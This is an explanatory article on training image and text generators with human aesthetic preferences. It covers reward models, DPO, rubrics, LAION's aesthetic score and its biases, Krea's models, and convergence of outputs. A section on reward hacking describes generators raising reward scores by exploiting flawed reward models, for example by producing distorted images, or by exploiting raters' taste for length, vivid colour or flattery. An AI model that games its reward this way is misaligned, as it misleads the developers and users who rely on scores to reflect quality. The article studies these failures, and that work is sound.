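# Training AI systems to meet human aesthetic judgement in design and creative work

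## What it means to train on human aesthetic judgement

Developers of generative AI train their systems partly on human judgements of quality, such as which of two images looks better, which web page a designer would rather hand to a client, or which paragraph reads well. They do this during post-training, the phase that follows a model's first large-scale training on text or images. In this phase, human judgement matters most for work that no program can grade, and visual design and creative writing are the clearest examples.

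Suppose a programmer asks a model for a function that sorts a list of dates. Ten unit tests, which compare the function's output on known inputs with the correct answers, can determine whether it works. Suppose instead that a promoter asks for a concert poster and receives two. One sets the band's name in huge capitals over a photograph. The other has a small line drawing, a single column of type and a lot of white space. Both give the right date and spell the venue correctly. Only a person can rank them, and someone who prefers the drawing cannot prove to someone who prefers the photograph that the drawing is better.

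### What a program can check

A verifier is a program or fixed rule that decides whether an output is correct. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), verifiers usually check for exact matches or run unit tests, and researchers have extended their use from mathematics and code to reading text in images and counting objects. Verifiers suit reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives a number (the reward) for each, and shifts towards the kinds of output that received higher rewards. The verifier's pass or fail can serve as the reward, so the model can attempt a task thousands of times without a person checking the outputs.

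A verifier can check some properties of a poster, such as whether the text contrasts enough with its background to be readable. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the main international standard for accessible web pages, define a contrast ratio based on the brightness of the text and its background. Black on white has a ratio of 21 to 1, and ordinary text needs at least 4.5 to 1. A program can compute this ratio for any pair of flat colours. It can also confirm that the date is present and that no line of type runs off the edge.

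No formula can determine whether a poster's layout is coherent, because that depends on how all its parts relate and on what the poster is for. A fixed rule such as "at most two typefaces" will pass dull posters and fail an old-fashioned playbill that uses six of them well. Whether a poster is "moving" is even harder to measure, because the word describes an effect on a person, and a program that has only the file can't observe that effect.

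*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of written grading criteria for language models, states that programs cannot check the vast majority of real-world tasks. Open-ended writing is one such task, and *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) observes that models optimised for it without a verifier tend to produce fluent but low-quality text, which readers call slop.

### From votes to a trained generator

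The standard way to train AI systems on human aesthetic judgement is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) introduces the problem with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, which he asked two chatbots to write in February 2025. The first is in neat rhyming couplets, while the second is looser and plays on the fish's three-second memory. He prints both and asks which is better, then contrasts this with the question of who is president of the United States, which has a right answer.

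The method starts with raters, the people who judge outputs for training or evaluation. They may be experts, paid workers without special training, or ordinary users of a product. A rater picks the better of two outputs for the same request, and the two outputs with that label make a preference pair. According to Lambert, this is useful because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Raters can also rank several outputs at once. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that established the recipe, they ranked between four and nine answers to each request, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Lambert recommends collecting the pairs from the same family of models that the developer is training, since each model's outputs have their own patterns and a preference learned from another model's outputs may not carry over.

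The developers next fit a reward model, a model that learns from the pairs to give any output a score and then stands in for the raters. For text it is usually a language model with a small extra layer that puts out a single number. The link between scores and votes is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a judge prefers one item to the other:

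P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores and e is about 2.718. Equal scores give each output a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring output a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. The formula can also be used to calculate the score gap from how raters split. If they split 60 to 40, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the gap is ln(1.5), about 0.41.

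Fitting means adjusting the reward model so that it assigns high probability to the choices raters made. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of that probability. It is 0.31 when the model scores the winner 1 point above the loser and 1.31 when it scores the winner 1 point below, so the penalty is largest for confident mistakes. If many raters vote on the same pair, the total penalty is lowest when the predicted split matches the actual one. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) states formally that minimising the penalty is the same as minimising the statistical distance between the raters' votes and the model's predictions.

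Only the differences between these scores matter, because adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A score of 8 therefore does not by itself mean that a poster is good. The same gap of 0.41 can also come from very different groups of people. In one group, everyone might find the two posters nearly equal and choose almost at random. In another, 60% might firmly prefer the photograph and 40% the drawing, and all of them would vote the same way if asked again. The pooled votes are identical in the two cases, and so are the fitted scores. Lambert warns of this problem when he writes that noisy preference data may mask differences between users, which the reward model then averages over.

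With the reward model in place, the developers turn to the generator, the model that produces the image, interface or text. They sample outputs from it, score them, and adjust it so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Without a brake the generator could wander far from anything the raters ever saw, into regions where the reward model's scores are guesswork. The developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the starting point, and train the generator to maximise

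E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(y | x) ‖ π₀(y | x))

The symbols stand for the following:

- x is the request and y is one output for it.
- π is the generator in training, and π(y | x) is the probability that it produces y in response to x.
- π₀ is a frozen copy of the generator from before this stage.
- r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that output.
- E is the average over requests and over the outputs that the generator produces for them.
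- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the generator's outputs. It is zero when the two models behave identically. An output that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start enters the average as ln 10, about 2.3.
- β is the price of drifting. A large β keeps the generator near its starting point, and a small one lets it chase the score.

The same objective can be used for text and images. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* applies it to diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. In this case, π₀ is the pre-trained image model.

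Lambert derives the exact solution, in which the best generator multiplies the starting probability of each output by e^(r/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose the two posters with the 60/40 vote are the only possible outputs and are equally likely at the start. With β at 1, the trained generator produces the photograph 60% of the time, matching the vote. With β at 0.1, the odds become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, and the photograph appears 98% of the time. A mild preference among raters can therefore produce nearly uniform output even when the reward model reflects their votes accurately. When the reward model is wrong, the same multiplication magnifies its error.

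Direct preference optimisation, which appeared in 2023, pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. It rearranges the formula that gives the best generator from the scores, so that it gives the scores from the best generator. An output's implied score is then β times the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its probability at the start of training, plus a term that cancels when two outputs answer the same request. Developers put these implied scores into the Bradley–Terry formula and train the generator directly, so that the chosen output in each pair gains probability relative to the rejected one. This takes less computing and is far simpler to build, but the generator learns from a fixed set of pairs and never has its new outputs scored during training.

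### Rubrics, judge models and ratings

A rubric supplies some of the reasons that a vote leaves out. It is a written list of criteria or yes/no questions against which a person or a model grades an output. For the concert poster, the questions might be whether a passer-by can read the date from across the street, whether the eye lands first on the band's name, and whether the type suits the music. The first question is close to one a verifier could settle, while the last is narrower than the original comparison but just as much a matter of taste. Rubrics can replace verifiers or work alongside them. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes one experiment in which a mixture of verifiable rewards for closed problems and rubric rewards for open ones did better than either kind alone.

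To save money, developers often apply the rubric with a judge model, a general language or vision-language model prompted to grade or compare outputs without special training for the task. Lambert reproduces an influential prompt for a judge model from MT-Bench, a test of chatbots. It instructs the model to weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and creativity, explain its judgement briefly, and give a verdict for A, B or a tie. It also instructs the model not to favour the longer answer or let the order of the answers affect its verdict, which suggests that the prompt's writers had seen models do both. Lambert reports that judge models have tended to score lower than reward models trained for the purpose on tests of how well they predict preferences.

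Many votes can also rank whole systems. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a public site where users compare anonymous outputs from two models and vote. It uses the votes to compute an Elo-type rating, based on the system Arpad Elo devised for chess. The rating follows the Bradley–Terry curve on a different scale. A lead of roughly 70 points corresponds to winning 60% of comparisons, 100 points to about 64%, and 400 points to about 91%. Like a reward score, the rating measures how a model compares with the other entrants, as judged by the people who chose to vote.

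### How to measure agreement

If two raters give opposite verdicts on most pairs, a model can learn little from their votes. The simplest measure of agreement is percentage agreement, the share of cases in which independent raters gave the same verdict. It is easy to read, but it overstates agreement because some verdicts match by chance. Two people who chose between pairs of posters by tossing coins would agree about half the time.

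Krippendorff's alpha corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. Suppose raters agree on 70% of pairs and the two possible verdicts are equally common. Observed disagreement is then 0.30, chance disagreement is 0.50, and alpha is 0.40. The correction is larger when one verdict dominates. If two raters each label 90% of posters "acceptable" but choose which ones at random, they will agree about 82% of the time, and alpha will be about zero.

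Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of items that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Say one designer ranks three posters P, Q, R and another ranks them P, R, Q. They agree that P beats both Q and R, but disagree about the order of Q and R, so tau is (2 − 1) / 3, or about 0.33. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1.

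None of these numbers shows whether raters disagreed through carelessness or because their tastes differ. Raters with an alpha of 0.3 may have rushed, or they may have looked carefully and preferred different things.

### Whose judgement counts

Training a reward model requires a definition of "good," and there are at least three candidates: what most viewers like, what trained judges approve of, and what the particular client wants.

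The Scottish philosopher David Hume sets out the case for the first view in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) before attacking it. The argument is that an opinion can be wrong because it refers to facts outside itself, but a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself, so a thousand different feelings about one poem are all equally right. On that view no rater is ever mistaken, and a developer can only count votes. The Bradley–Terry model does this well, and large numbers of ordinary users will vote without pay.

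Hume thought the principle that all tastes are equal looks plausible only when the works are close in quality. Readers would find it absurd to rank John Ogilby, a minor poet, level with Milton, and would not feel obliged to respect the feelings of anyone who did. Hume's alternative is that some people perceive more than others, which he supports with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a cask of wine. One finds it good apart from a hint of leather, the other good apart from a hint of iron. The company laughs at both of them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. For Hume, a true judge has good sense, delicacy of feeling, practice, wide experience of comparing works and freedom from prejudice, and the standard of taste is the "joint verdict" of such people (paragraph 23 in the Hume Texts Online numbering).

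A person can gain practice and make comparisons, so this standard is less mysterious than talk of taste usually is. In *Why We Like Things*, Nguyen (2026) recalls that nineteenth-century Britain treated taste as something to teach the public. The politician William Ewart pressed Parliament in 1835 to spread knowledge of design, and a committee's report then led to publicly funded design schools in London and the manufacturing towns.

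The main objection is that Hume's definition may be circular, because good art is what true judges endorse, and one recognises true judges by their endorsement of good art. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume’s Aesthetics* traces this complaint through several commentators and adds a later version, due to the philosopher Peter Kivy. One can escape the circle by choosing judges for the five qualities, but deciding whether a judge's feelings are delicate enough, or whether the judge has made the right comparisons, again requires taste. Hume answered that whether a person has good sense or prejudice is a question of fact, however hard to settle. This meets only part of the objection. A developer can check a judge's years of practice or conflicts of interest, but design has no test of delicacy like emptying the cask in Hume's wine-tasting story.

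In practice, developers hire judges by their credentials and hope they will agree, although researchers have measured considerable disagreement among professional designers. A panel that labels posters for an afternoon also captures little of Hume's standard, which on the encyclopedia's reading is the consensus of qualified judges across long periods and several cultures.

The client's standard is the most modest of the three, and perhaps the most natural for commissioned work. Hume allows for it when he says that every work has a purpose, and that a critic should judge it by its fitness for that purpose and from the position of its intended audience. He also grants that some differences in taste are blameless: a reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and no standard can settle which is right. If the promoter wants the photograph because the band's followers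 will recognise it, the preference of ten admired designers for the drawing does not show that she is wrong. The practical difficulty is that the score r(x, y) depends only on the request and the output, not on who is judging. A developer must add the judge as an input, or train a separate reward model for each client from the few votes that client can provide.

### Two ways to win without improving

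Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving what it was meant to measure, or while damaging it. In aesthetic training it takes two forms, which require different evidence.

A generator can exploit the reward model by producing outputs that the model scores highly but the raters would have rejected. A direct test is to show outputs from several points in training to new raters of the same kind as the original ones, without revealing which output came from which point. If the score keeps rising while the raters' preference for newer outputs stalls or reverses, the generator is exploiting the model. An easier check is to track scores that weren't used in training. If they fall as the trained score rises, that is a warning sign, although they may miss the same flaws as the reward model.

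Developers can test a reward model before training a generator on it by having it score pairs of images in which one is clean and the other has a known defect. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test, using visible defects such as distorted objects. HPS, a widely used model of human preferences between images, scored the clean image higher in 108 of 202 pairs, barely better than chance. Training on such a score does little to discourage deformities, and the image models in the same study learned to produce them. The set is small and the researchers chose the defects, so the result shows a weakness but not how often it matters in ordinary use.

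In the other form, the generator exploits the raters themselves. The reward model may predict their votes perfectly, but the votes favour something other than quality, such as long answers, vivid colours or a flattering tone. *Aligning Autoresearch* treats verbosity as a standard case of reward hacking and argues that preferences from non-expert raters cannot certify expert quality. Most preference labels come from something like a first reading, which Hume said brings a flutter of thought that confuses the judgement. He also observed that a florid, superficial beauty pleases at first and then palls.

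More votes of the same kind cannot expose this, because new raters will be misled in the same way. The evidence has to come from people in a better position to judge. The same raters might look again after a week or live with the work for a while, or experts might compare the outputs without knowing how the first vote went. An experimenter can also match outputs for length or colour saturation and see whether the advantage disappears. This test can mislead, since an answer is sometimes longer because it contains more of value. For a poster, box office results can also provide evidence.

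| | Reward model's score | Fresh votes from the same kind of rater | Slower or more expert judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | Rises | Rise | Rises |
| Generator exploits the reward model | Rises | Flat or falling | Flat or falling |
| Generator exploits the raters | Rises | Rise | Flat or falling |

The last column is based on the assumption that some judgement has more authority than the quick vote, and the three standards differ on whether any does. Someone who thinks good design is whatever most viewers like on sight would consider the case in the third row of the table a success. Calling it a failure requires giving more authority to the viewers' own second look, to trained judges or to the client, and then explaining what happens when these disagree.

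## Choosing images by taste: LAION's aesthetic score and Krea's image model

Human taste can shape an image generator before anyone votes on its outputs, because somebody has to choose the pictures it learns from. In August 2022 LAION, a non-profit that compiles open datasets, released a small model that predicts how much people will like a picture, and used it to sort more than two billion images. The developers of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, trained its first version on roughly the top quarter of those images. Three years later Krea, which makes image tools for creative professionals, instead tuned a generator to a narrow taste that its own staff had chosen. Its researchers believed that averaging many people's tastes was one reason generated images had come to look alike.

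### How LAION turned a picture into a score

LAION's predictor estimates how people would answer the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" It is a reward model, except that it learned from ratings of single images and not from preference pairs. Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, describes how it works. CLIP, an OpenAI model that represents images and captions in the same mathematical space, first converts the picture into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding. Pictures with similar content get similar embeddings. The predictor then multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

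score = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₇₆₈e₇₆₈ + b

The e's are the numbers in the embedding, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. Training adjusts the weights and b until the scores come close to people's ratings.

This takes little enough compute to run on billions of pictures, but it is crude. The predictor cannot respond to anything that CLIP leaves out of the embedding. Because the formula is a weighted sum, a given change in the embedding changes every picture's score by the same amount. If a shift towards soft focus raises the score of a wedding portrait, the same shift raises the score of a news photograph by as much. The predictor cannot reward blur in one picture and penalise it in another unless CLIP has already encoded the difference.

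The first version learned from only 5,000 ratings. For the second, LAION combined three larger collections and tried more complicated networks. Some of these predicted the ratings slightly more accurately, but Schuhmann kept the simple formula because his team subjectively preferred the images it ranked highest. He then scored the 2.37 billion images in LAION's main dataset that had English captions, and published subsets with different score cut-offs.

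| Minimum score | Images that remain | Share of the 2.37 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.2 billion | 51% |
| 5 | 600 million | 25% |
| 6 | 12 million | 0.5% |
| 6.5 | 625,000 | 0.03% |

The team behind Stable Diffusion used the subset with scores of 5 or more. Other researchers have since used the 6.5 subset to fine-tune image generators and have used the score to grade generated images.

### Whose ratings they were

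Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, pieced together the predictor's history from code, datasets and an unlisted video in which Schuhmann explains how he built it. About 60% of the training images are photographs from DPChallenge, an English-language photography competition site, whose members rated them between 2002 and 2012. Each photograph has about 210 ratings on average. Another 34% are AI-generated images from Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, which 294 AI enthusiasts rated. The 50 most active raters supplied 87.4% of those ratings, and the typical image has one rating. The remaining 6% are logos, rated by 18 volunteers.

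The documentation for the AI-generated images warns that the volunteers probably lived mostly in the United States and Europe and that their taste would lean towards fantasy and the "nerdy". But the predictor outputs only a number, so a developer who filters with it has no reason to read the warning.

The three collections don't measure exactly the same thing either. DPChallenge members judge photographs against a theme, so a 6 in a contest about skies is not comparable with a 6 in a contest about fear. The computer scientists who compiled those photographs in 2012 found that grim themes got lower scores and that the pictures voters disagreed on most tended to be unconventional. They published the full spread of votes so that others could study the disagreement. LAION trained its predictor on the averages, so a photograph that half the voters loved and half hated counts the same in training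 as one that everybody found middling.

### Which pictures score well

Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on 81,444 works from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly modern Western art, and on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. They also examined the captions of the 1.2 billion images that LAION had scored at 4.5 or above.

On WikiArt, the predictor tends to give realistic views and faces higher scores. Landscapes, cityscapes and portraits make up 39% of the collection but 73% of the works that score at least 6.5. Of the 214 pictures by Édouard Cortès, who painted Paris streets, 208 reach that score, compared with one of Pablo Picasso's 762 and none of Salvador Dalí's or Andy Warhol's, though few critics would rank Cortès above all three. The median abstract painting scores 4.94, which is below the cut-off for Stable Diffusion's training images, so that cut-off would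 remove at least half of WikiArt's abstract paintings. The median landscape scores 5.87, well above the cut-off.

Only 177 of the museum's images reach 6.5. They include 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints, and 55 of the 177 are by Hokusai or Hiroshige. No African, Islamic, Egyptian or Oceanian work reaches that score. Taylor and colleagues interpret this as an "imperial gaze" that judges art by white Western taste. The figures more firmly support a narrower claim, that the predictor gives low scores to photographs of three-dimensional objects wherever they come from. European sculpture and decorative arts have a median of 4.72, against 4.71 for the department covering Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania, and Greek and Roman art has the lowest median of all. The researchers also mention the preference for flat, figurative art as a partial explanation. Either way, if a developer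 filters images with the score, traditions that work mainly in carving, metal or cloth will mostly disappear from the top subsets.

Captions of LAION images with aesthetic scores above 6.5 contain words for women more often than chance would predict, and words for men or for gay, lesbian and transgender people less often. Captions are an imperfect guide to what a picture contains. But while looking for training images, Krea's researchers also found the score biased towards women, as well as towards blurred backgrounds, soft textures and brightness.

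Taylor and colleagues suggest that the score may favour realism because photographs make up a large share of the training data. They did not test this, which would require training the same formula on other people's ratings and comparing the results. They conclude that it would be more honest to describe the score as a measure of photorealism than as a measure of quality.

*Aesthetics in Visual Training Datasets* (Offerman, 2023), a smaller study done as a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested whether the rating question itself was at fault. Offerman paid crowdworkers to judge pictures of buildings. Some answered LAION's question, while others rated "aesthetic value", ranked images or chose between two. LAION's wording did as well as the alternatives that had more support in psychology, and ranking did worse. The predictor's scores partly matched her participants' ratings,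 with the clearest gaps at the extremes. Her samples were small and covered only buildings, so she could easily have missed a real difference between the methods. The gaps at the extremes still matter, because anyone who keeps only images scoring above 6 is relying on the predictor where it matched people least. The predictor has done even worse on graphic design, where it predicted professional designers' choices in the TASTE dataset no better than chance.

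### Tuning on a few chosen pictures

A developer who distrusts an automatic score can have people choose the images by hand, if the generator needs few enough of them. Meta tested this in 2023, when Dai, Hou and colleagues (*Emu*) trained an image generator on 1.1 billion captioned images and then fine-tuned it on 2,000. To choose those 2,000, they used automatic filters, including an aesthetic score, to discard most of a pool of billions. General annotators cut the remainder to 20,000, and specialists who knew photography picked the final set, judging composition, light, colour, background and whether the picture told a story.

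Raters who compared the generator before and after this tuning preferred the tuned version's images for visual appeal 82.9% of the time. Against SDXL, then a leading open generator, they preferred Emu in 68.4% of comparisons on a public set of prompts and 71.3% on Meta's own set. Tuning on two thousand pictures can shift a generator towards the better-composed horses it could already produce, though it can't teach it what a horse looks like. The size of the effect suggests that the generator had most of the ability before tuning. Because raters judged the images on appeal, the experiment shows that a few specialists could pick pictures that please others. It didn't test whether a taste that pleases fewer people would be worth training on.

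Krea took up that question in July 2025 with FLUX.1 Krea, an open-weight image generator built with the German company Black Forest Labs. Krea wanted to avoid the "AI look", which the blog post *The Rise of Opinionated Models* (2025) describes as shiny and bright, with waxy skin and too much background blur. In a technical write-up that the post quotes at length, Krea's researchers blamed developers for chasing technical tests, such as whether a model can draw a wine glass full to the brim, while genuine texture and variety of style suffered. They also blamed the habit of using the same few aesthetic scores to choose training images. They considered LAION's score useful for removing bad images but harmful for finding good ones.

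Krea began with a "raw" generator from Black Forest Labs, one without the usual polish of post-training. The model has 12 billion parameters, according to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*. Krea then trained it in two stages:

1. In supervised fine-tuning, the generator learned from images that Krea's staff had picked by hand. LoraAI's *BFL & Krea Release Major Open-Source Image Model Focused on Ultra-Realistic Details* reports that they added synthetic images from Krea 1, the company's earlier generator.
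2. In preference optimisation, it learned from preference pairs. Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea* names the method as TPO, a relative of the direct preference optimisation that Lambert describes.

Krea treated this as deliberate mode collapse. Mode collapse is usually a fault, in which a generator that could produce many kinds of output produces only a few. Krea thought first-stage training should cover as many kinds of image as possible, including ugly ones, and post-training should then narrow the range.

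The evidence that it worked is thin. Black Forest Labs claims that in human preference tests the model beat earlier open generators and equalled FLUX1.1 pro, the company's closed product. That is a developer's claim about its own model, and it relies on pooled preference, which Krea had criticised as a measure. *The Rise of Opinionated Models* examines the style more directly. Its author had a chatbot describe three photographs in detail, then gave the descriptions to FLUX.1 Krea and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Detailed descriptions worked better than vague ones because they fixed the subject and left mainly the style to vary. OpenAI's images followed the text more closely but had the familiar glossy look, and the author preferred Krea's. The author was the only judge, compared just three pairs, and knew which model had made each image.

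### What happens when tastes are averaged

Krea's researchers object to pooled preference data mainly because people's tastes in style conflict. More votes from more people help with readable text or correct anatomy, which have a right answer, but the researchers call mixing tastes in style "almost adversarial". In their example, one user loves high-fashion photography and another likes minimalist drawings. A model could easily satisfy either user alone, but one trained on both sets of votes leans too little in either direction to please them.

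If 60 of 100 viewers prefer a safe image and 40 prefer a bold one made for the same request, a generator that only maximises the score fitted to their votes will always make the safe image. The other 40 viewers will never get the kind of image they prefer.

By the usual measure, this is the right thing to do. A randomly chosen viewer prefers the safe image 60% of the time. A generator that made the safe image in 60% of cases and the bold one in 40%, regardless of the viewer, would match the viewer's preference only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A developer who counts votes would therefore see variety as a loss of eight percentage points. A generator can do better than 60% only if it has information about which kind of viewer it is serving, and it could then in principle reach 100%. This is why models fitted to one person's votes, as in the DesignPref dataset, are attractive.

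Averaging ratings can have a stranger result. For example, Krea's two users might score three images from 1 to 10, the third of which tastefully blends the two styles.

| | Fashion enthusiast | Minimalist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion photograph | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Minimalist drawing | 2 | 9 | 5.5 |
| Blend | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |

The blend gets the highest average rating although it is nobody's favourite. A predictor trained on average ratings, as LAION's was, will score it highest, and a generator trained to raise that score will favour images like it. The numbers are invented, and a less appealing blend would lose. But the same result can occur even when the raters are careful and the reward model predicts their average ratings accurately.

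### Evidence that outputs converge

The best measurements of lost variety come from text. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 real chatbot requests that have no single right answer, such as asking for a story idea or a slogan. They sampled 50 answers to the same request from the same model, at settings meant to encourage variety, and measured their similarity by comparing embeddings. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between two answers was above 0.8, where 1 means identical.

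Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Part of that similarity is harmless, because answers to the same request always share some vocabulary. But when 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, nearly all the answers fell into two clusters, one calling time a river and the other a weaver. That overlap is harder to explain by the wording of the request, which doesn't mention rivers.

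The same researchers collected 31,250 human judgements, with 25 people rating each item. Reward models and judge models matched human ratings less well on answers that people disagreed about, even when the answers were of similar overall quality. Reward models are therefore least reliable where a developer who wants variety most needs them. The study does not isolate the cause of the convergence. Models from different companies learn from much of the same web text, and some learn from one another's outputs.

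Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose one cause that lies with the raters. Psychologists have long found that people like what is familiar and easy to process. If raters favour familiar text even when it is no better, their votes will contain a bonus for typicality:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · ln π₀(y | x)

Here r_true is the quality that the votes should measure, π₀ is again the model before preference training, and α is the strength of the raters' taste for the familiar. To estimate α, the researchers used 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct. In these pairs, the answer to which a base model assigned higher probability tended to get the higher rating for helpfulness. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

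Even a small bonus has a large effect once training multiplies it. With the bonus included, Lambert's solution for the best generator gives each output a probability of

π₀(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · e^(r_true/β)

before rescaling. Take two equally good opening lines, one of them twice as probable as the other at the start. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, the exponent is 3, and training makes the more familiar line eight times as probable. Neither line improved, and no rater had to dislike the rarer one.

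The paper's remedy is to change the prompt rather than the training. The user asks for several answers, each with the model's estimate of its probability, instead of just one. In creative writing, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as asking directly. A model that had entirely lost its rarer answers could not recover them this way, so preference training must suppress much of the variety rather than remove it.

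These results make Krea's complaint more plausible, because they show convergence in another medium and a way for ordinary preferences to cause it. They may not apply to pictures, though. People may like a familiar phrase and a familiar composition for different reasons, and neither study measured what happens when an image generator learns from pooled votes.

### When everyone uses the same taste

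Krea's next generator moved away from a single narrow taste. In *Krea 2 Technical Report* (June 2026), Lee, Millon and colleagues complain that image models have converged on a few default styles, and they present Krea 2 as a tool for exploring many. They still refuse to choose pictures by aesthetic score, because it may penalize motion blur or softness that the photographer intended. In the first stage of training, they use such scores only to discard extremely poor images, never to give high-scoring images extra weight. They also exclude all AI-generated images from that stage, because they found that even a small proportion biased the model's output.

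The later stages retain part of the FLUX.1 Krea recipe. Small hand-picked sets still guide the fine-tuning, but Krea now trains a separate version for each visual domain and merges them afterwards. Merging yields diminishing returns late in training, as improvements to one version begin to conflict with improvements to another. In-house annotators who know the model's quirks provide the preference labels, and the final reinforcement learning then uses a reward model for general aesthetics. Krea therefore still trains on a general aesthetic score despite having warned against a "global" preference, though its own staff supply at least some of the judgements behind its models.

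The report gives direct evidence of lost variety in images. Krea 2 comes with a prompt expander, a language model that turns a short request into a detailed description for the generator. When Lee and colleagues trained the expander to earn high image scores, it tended to settle on one safe style, so they added a reward for visual differences among images made from the same prompt. They tried reducing this reward over time, but the outputs quickly grew alike again once its weight became too small, so they had to keep it throughout training.

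Krea also lets users steer the style with reference images and offers an open "Raw" version of the model for people who want to fine-tune it to their own taste. Krea co-founder Diego Rodriguez told Fast Company Middle East that he wants to supply the sword and not the samurai (*The remarkably human task of giving AI 'good enough' taste*).

A deliberately chosen taste can produce work as uniform as an averaged one does. The magazine reports that Claude Design, a tool Anthropic launched in April 2026, has a particular look that is already spreading across the internet. If nine out of ten people who need a web page use the same generator, most new pages will have the gradients its makers like, however distinctive those gradients seemed at first. Similarly, Schuhmann chose the formula and training data mix for LAION's predictor largely by looking at the results and deciding what he liked, and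 other developers then adopted its score as a general measure of quality.

Defenders of opinionated models can argue that many models with strong tastes are better than one with a weak, averaged taste, because users can pick among them. That works if the models really differ and people do choose. *The Rise of Opinionated Models* favours the approach but observes that only a small group of enthusiasts and professionals will work to steer a generator away from its defaults. Everyone else will type a short request and accept the result. In Krea 2, that result depends heavily on what the prompt expander adds.

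## What happens when an image generator is trained to raise a preference score

LAION's predictor learned from ratings of single pictures, most of them photographs. Since 2023, researchers have also built reward models from votes on generated images, and developers have trained image generators to raise these models' scores. In published experiments the scores usually rose, but the pictures often gained garish colours, extra limbs or people not mentioned in the prompt.

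### Reward models built from votes

Four of these reward models appear often in the research: ImageReward, PickScore and two versions of the Human Preference Score, HPSv2 and HPSv3. All four take the prompt as well as the image, so unlike LAION's predictor, they can give a low score to an attractive picture of the wrong subject.

| Reward model | Year | Votes it learned from | Built on | Agreement with people's choices |
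|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 2023 | About 137,000 comparisons by trained annotators | BLIP | 65.3% |
| PickScore | 2023 | More than 500,000 by users of a public web app | CLIP | 69.5% |
| HPSv2 | 2023 | About 800,000 by hired annotators | CLIP | 70.1% |
| HPSv3 | 2025 | About 1.2 million by annotators | Qwen2-VL | 74.8% |

BLIP is a relative of CLIP, and Qwen2-VL is a much larger vision-language model. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the last column, which shows how often each model gave the higher score to the image people had chosen, averaged across four collections of votes. Random guessing would score 50%, so even HPSv3 gets only about halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Some misses are unavoidable because people also disagree with one another.

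The averages obscure how much a preference score's accuracy can vary between datasets. HPSv2 matched 82.6% of human choices in the dataset built for it, but only 64.7% in the newer one built for HPSv3. This matters because training also moves the generator towards images unlike those the raters saw.

ImageReward is now used mostly for evaluation, but HPSv2 and PickScore, also from 2023, are still used in training. Hong and colleagues list several training methods from 2025 that rely on HPSv2 or a minor update of it, and one, Flow-GRPO, that uses PickScore. In 2026, Liu and colleagues kept PickScore out of training so they could use it as an independent check.

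### How group-relative training works

Flow-GRPO adapts group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method first used on language models, to image generators. The generator makes several images for one prompt and learns from how their scores compare. One round goes as follows:

1. The generator produces a group of images for the same prompt, typically eight or more. Many current generators follow a fixed path from the starting noise to the finished picture, so Flow-GRPO adds a little fresh noise at each step. The images then differ, and the developers can calculate how probable each step was.
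2. The reward model scores every image.
3. The developers subtract the group's average score from each image's score. An image therefore gets no credit for belonging to an easy prompt on which everything scores well.
4. They divide the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. This gives each image its advantage.
5. They adjust the generator so that the steps leading to images with positive advantages become more probable, and those leading to images with negative advantages less so.

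In symbols, the advantage of image i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where rᵢ is its score and r stands for all the scores in the group. Two brakes limit the adjustment in the last step. Clipping caps how far one update can change the probability of a step, and the usual Kullback–Leibler penalty limits drift.

Dividing by the standard deviation keeps the updates about the same size whether a reward model's scores run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. It also discards information about how much the images differed in score. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as a cause of reward hacking.

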